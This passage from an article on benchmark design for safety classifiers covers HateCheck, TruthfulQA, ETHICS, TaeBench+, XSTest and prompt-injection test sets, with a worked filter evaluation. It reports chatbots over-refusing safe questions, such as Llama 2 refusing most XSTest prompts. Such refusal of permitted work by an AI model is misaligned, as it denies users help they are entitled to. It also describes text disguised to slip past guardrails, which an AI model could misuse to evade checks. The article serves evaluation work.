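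Because the team also kept the cases Perspective got right, they could narrow down a weakness. Perspective got all 51 reclaimed uses of three slurs wrong but 23 of the 30 reclaimed uses of two others right, so its difficulty was mostly with certain words. The templates also let the team compare the same sentences about different groups. Perspective's accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups, while one of the research models was 34.9% accurate for women and at least 69% accurate for every other group.

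A good result on such a test shows only that the tool lacks one weakness, on sentences like those in the test. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using HateCheck alongside test sets of real hate speech. The tests also depend on the language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts most of them to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless homonyms of slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

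Two other methods from 2020 influenced HateCheck. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Ribeiro and colleagues, presented CheckList, a framework for language tasks in general. Röttger and colleagues put more work into choosing the abilities and checking the labels for one task. The idea of small alterations came from contrast sets, proposed by Matt Gardner and colleagues. To build a contrast set, researchers take examples from an existing dataset and change each one just enough to change its gold label. Contrast sets therefore keep the original dataset's topics, whereas the coverage of functional tests depends on what their writers thought to list.

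### A filtered part and an unfiltered part

Some benchmark builders filter one part of their test set against a model and publish a second part unfiltered. The difference between a model's scores on the two parts can then show how much the filtering affected them.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested their first questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and removed those it answered correctly in every one of several runs, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 questions without testing them on the model.

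Lin and colleagues publish average truth scores, from 0 to 1, for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones. The scores for the filtered questions follow by arithmetic:

| Model (2021 or earlier) | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version, standard prompt (filtering model) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| The same model, prompted to be careful | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
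| GPT-3, second-largest version | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-J | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The filtering model scored 0.14 lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. Part of this gap could exist because the filtered questions are harder for everyone. The held-out models provide an estimate of that part, so

effect of being the filtering model ≈ its gap − the gap of a held-out model

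The effect is about 0.09 compared with GPT-J, whose gap is 0.05, and about 0.13 compared with GPT-2. The GPT-J estimate may be lower because that model shares more of GPT-3's mistakes, so the formula counts some of the effect as general difficulty. Chance also matters, since a gap of 0.05 is within the margin of error for this many questions.

GPT-3 scores clearly lower than GPT-J on the full set of questions, but the two are nearly level on the unfiltered ones (0.284 and 0.287), so most of GPT-3's disadvantage was an artefact of the filtering.

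The filtering also affected the paper's best-known finding, that larger models are less truthful. On the full set of questions, each larger version of GPT-3 scored lower than the one before. On the unfiltered questions, the largest version scored slightly higher than the second-largest, though its score of 0.284 was still well below the smallest version's 0.378. The general finding still holds, and GPT-J's family, which was not used in the filtering, shows a similar decline. Readers can check this only because the paper reports separate scores.

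The gap nearly disappeared with the careful prompt, which told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. That reply counts as truthful. The filtering had found weaknesses of the model combined with one particular prompt. For a guardrail built on a language model, the prompt is therefore part of the tool under test, along with the version and the threshold.

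Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in the unfiltered part after learning what GPT-3 got wrong, and they expected models to fail on them, so these questions are not a random sample. GPT-3's score of 0.28 is a fairer figure than 0.14, but it doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 told its users the truth. As Lin and colleagues point out, they did not collect the questions from a deployed system.

#### An ordinary test set and a hard one

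*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) divided a much larger dataset in a similar way. Its ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples and tests whether models can predict people's moral judgements about everyday situations. The team used a procedure similar to AFLite, with compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa as the filtering models. The hardest examples became the Hard Test set, and a sample of the rest became the ordinary Test set after another check of the labels.

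| Model | Ordinary test set | Hard test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% | 0 points |
| GPT-3, given a few examples | 39.3% | 32.3% | 7.0 points |
| BERT-base | 51.6% | 24.0% | 27.6 points |
| BERT-large | 56.1% | 27.7% | 28.4 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0% | 44.1% | 23.9 points |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0% | 47.9% | 23.1 points |

GPT-3 is 12 points behind BERT-base on the ordinary set and 8 points ahead on the hard one. The filter may have made the hard set especially difficult for BERT-base because BERT-base resembles a filtering model, although ALBERT lost almost as much as RoBERTa-large and no version of ALBERT took part in the filtering. Another possible explanation is that all the models except GPT-3 had trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset, as the filtering models had. They may have learned to rely on accidental clues in those examples,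 and the filter then removed those clues from the hard set. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A tester could find out by filtering again with a different model, or by training GPT-3 on the dataset as the others were.

The ordinary set is easier than the original pool because the team removed the hardest examples first. On the task about everyday moral judgements, the hard set contains about 18% of all the examples. BERT-base scored 86.5% on the ordinary set and 48.7% on the hard one, so weighting the two by their shares gives about 80% for the whole pool. The extra label check makes this a rough estimate. A builder can avoid this problem by drawing the ordinary set at random before filtering anything.

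### Harmless counterparts

A tool can score well on a test with only harmful items by flagging too much, or on one with only harmless items by flagging too little. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of defences for language models, found that the defence SmoothLLM did poorly on harmless prompts, a problem its developers' evaluation had not shown.

Zhu and colleagues added harmless texts to their set of disguised toxic comments and named the result TaeBench+. To make these, they used the same 25 programs to alter harmless texts until a classifier flagged them. Automatic checks again removed texts whose meaning had changed. The table shows how the four tools performed on texts made from Wikipedia comments.

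| Tool | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Average accuracy on the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 60.3% | 65% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 21.7% | 33.4% | 72% |
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% | 41% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% | 60% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest toxic texts, but it flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Llama Guard did the reverse. OpenAI's service had the highest average of accuracy on toxic texts and accuracy on harmless texts. Detoxify, an openly available classifier, averaged less than the 50% that a tool would get by flagging everything.

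The harmless half is also useful when developers repair a tool. Zhu and colleagues trained a small classifier on disguised toxic texts, which reduced its miss rate from 75% to 15% but raised its false positive rate from 56% to 75%. When they added an equal number of harmless texts to the training, the miss rate was 16% and the false positive rate was 53%. Testing only on toxic texts would have made the first repair look slightly better.

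TaeBench+ has far fewer harmless texts than toxic ones, and the two sets don't correspond one to one. It contains 1,575 harmless and 38,539 toxic texts from Wikipedia, and 126 harmless and 15,989 toxic texts from Twitter. Detoxify flagged 81.3% of the harmless Wikipedia texts as toxic but 2.4% of the harmless tweets, so its rank depends heavily on which harmless texts the tester uses.

#### Matched pairs

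Closer matching makes it easier to tell why a tool fails. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Changing a few words in these questions produced 200 unsafe counterparts, such as how to kill a person. Most safe questions have their own counterpart, but each pair of questions about discrimination or privacy shares one.

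XSTest uses safe questions to test whether chatbots refuse too much, and it also includes unsafe questions that they should refuse. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model fully or partly refused only 1.6%, which would have ranked it first on the safe questions alone, but it also answered even the most dangerous questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones.

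Guardrail developers now use the same questions. Arbiter, a guardrail from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flags 4.8% of the safe ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a successor, LR-Guard, which flags 4.0%, and presents this as an improvement. But the difference is only 2 questions out of 250. Both papers also report F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful. The F1 scores imply that Arbiter missed 6 of the 200 unsafe questions and LR-Guard missed 9. In total, LR-Guard made 19 errors and Arbiter made 18, which suggests that LR-Guard is slightly more lenient rather than better.

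*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses a newer guardrail test set to evaluate small, fast classifiers that screen messages for prompt injection, an attempt to override a language model's instructions. The set has 125 attacks and 125 harmless messages of similar length, so a classifier can't tell them apart by length. Fifty of the harmless messages are legitimate technical questions that contain security terms, which makes them harder to classify. The larger classifiers flagged none of the 125 harmless messages, and the paper concludes that they don't block such technical questions too often. However, its 2.9% upper limit on their false positive rate covers all 125 harmless messages. The same calculation for the 50 technical questions alone gives 7.1%.

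Some sets still contain only the harmless half. *NotInject*, for example, consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of an attack. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guardrail flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, which is good evidence that the words themselves influence it. The guardrail ShieldGemma flagged none, but it also caught only about a third of the harmful public prompts in Young's study, so its perfect score may mean that it rarely flags anything. *TRACE*, however, reports that ShieldGemma models wrongly block large amounts of safe content. Differences in model version, threshold or subject could explain this conflict, which a single harmless set can't resolve.

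#### Scoring pairs together

A tester with matched items can also count a pair as correct only if the tool gets both items right. Hendrycks and colleagues score some of their tasks this way, using groups of related examples. A model that guesses on four yes-or-no examples has a 1/2⁴, or 6.3%, chance of getting all four right.

For pairs, a tool that flags everything gets 0%, and so does one that flags nothing. If a tool flags a share *f* of all items at random, the expected pair score is

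*f*(1 − *f*)

which is never more than 25%. The pair score also contains information that the two separate rates lack. A tool that is right about 80% of the harmful halves and 80% of the harmless ones could have a pair score anywhere from 60% to 80%. The low end means that its mistakes fall on different pairs, as they would if it were reacting to words that both halves share.

### A worked design for one filter

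Suppose the owner of the invented moderation filter wants to know how well it works on a particular website, what it gets wrong, and whether to replace it with a rival. Testers could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claims.** The claims concern version 4.2 of the filter at a threshold of 0.5. Before testing, the testers decide to call a type of comment a weakness if the filter's error rate on it is at least 20 percentage points above its rate for the site as a whole.
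2. **Draw a random sample.** They take 5,000 comments posted in one month, without looking at the filter's verdicts.
3. **Search for weaknesses.** They use other comments for this, so that the search doesn't influence the sample. They read the filter's past errors, question the site's moderators, and spend a week writing comments against the live filter. This yields 90 confirmed failures, which suggest that the filter has trouble with veiled insults, with misspelled insults, and with people who quote hate to condemn it.
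4. **Write functional tests.** Four people who have not seen the filter's answers write 200 pairs for each suspected weakness, each pair with a hateful and a harmless half. They don't use templates, and nobody runs the pairs through the filter until the set is final.
5. **Check the labels.** Five people label each written comment without seeing the intended label or the filter's verdict. The testers drop a pair if fewer than four of the five agree with the intended label on either half. Three people label each comment in the random sample, also without seeing the verdicts, and note whether it belongs to one of the three suspected types. Here the majority label stands and the testers drop nothing, because debatable comments are part of what the filter has to handle.
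6. **Score the rival.** The testers use a separate batch of comments to set the rival's threshold so that it also wrongly flags about 5% of acceptable comments. They run both filters on the sample and the pairs, and record versions and dates.

The labelling takes about 21,000 judgements, slightly more than HateCheck needed. In the random sample, 1,000 comments are hateful and 4,000 are acceptable. The filter misses 200 of the hateful ones (20%) and flags 200 of the acceptable ones (5%), while the rival misses 215 (21.5%) and also flags 200. The results on the written pairs are:

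| Test | Pairs left | Hateful halves caught: filter / rival | Harmless halves flagged: filter / rival | Both halves right: filter / rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 180 | 95% / 90% | 70% / 20% | 28% / 72% |
| Misspelled insults | 190 | 92% / 80% | 4% / 5% | 88% / 76% |
| Veiled insults | 150 | 50% / 54% | 8% / 8% | 45% / 49% |

Each result supports a different sentence in the report:

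| Result | What the testers can write |
|---|---|
| Filter's errors in the random sample | "In the month tested, version 4.2 missed about 20% of hateful comments on this site and wrongly flagged about 5% of acceptable ones." |
| Both filters on the random sample | "The sample does not show which filter misses fewer hateful comments." |
| The 90 failures from the search | "Version 4.2 gets these 90 comments wrong." |
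| Pairs that quote hate | "The filter flags most of the test comments that quote hate to condemn it. The rival flags far fewer." |
| Pairs with misspelled insults | "The search found some misspelled insults that the filter misses, but the test found no general weakness." |
| Pairs with veiled insults | "Both filters miss about half of the veiled insults in the test." |

The second sentence is based on a paired comparison. If the two filters disagree on 115 of the hateful comments, the 1.5-point difference has a margin of error of 2.1 points.

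The testers should not combine the parts into one score. Adding the written pairs to the random sample would raise the filter's measured false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%, which isn't the rate for the site or for any kind of comment. The 90 failures shouldn't count toward any rate.

The parts can still help to interpret each other. Suppose that 60 of the acceptable comments in the random sample quote hate to condemn it, and the filter flags 39 of them, or 65%. This is close enough to the 70% in the functional test to suggest that the comments written for that test resemble real ones. These 39 comments are about a fifth of the filter's 200 false alarms, so fixing all of them would reduce the false positive rate from 5% to about 4%. The sample also contains 250 veiled insults, and the filter misses 125 of them, well over half of its 200 misses. The filter fails on a larger share of the comments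 that quote hate, but veiled insults are more common, so the owner would prevent more errors by improving the filter on those.

The comparison with the rival is still biased. The testers kept every pair, but they chose all three subjects by searching for the first filter's weaknesses. The rival may be bad at something they never thought to test, such as insults in another language. To compare the two fairly on functional tests, the testers would have to spend another week searching for the rival's failures, write pairs for those, and run both filters on the new pairs too.
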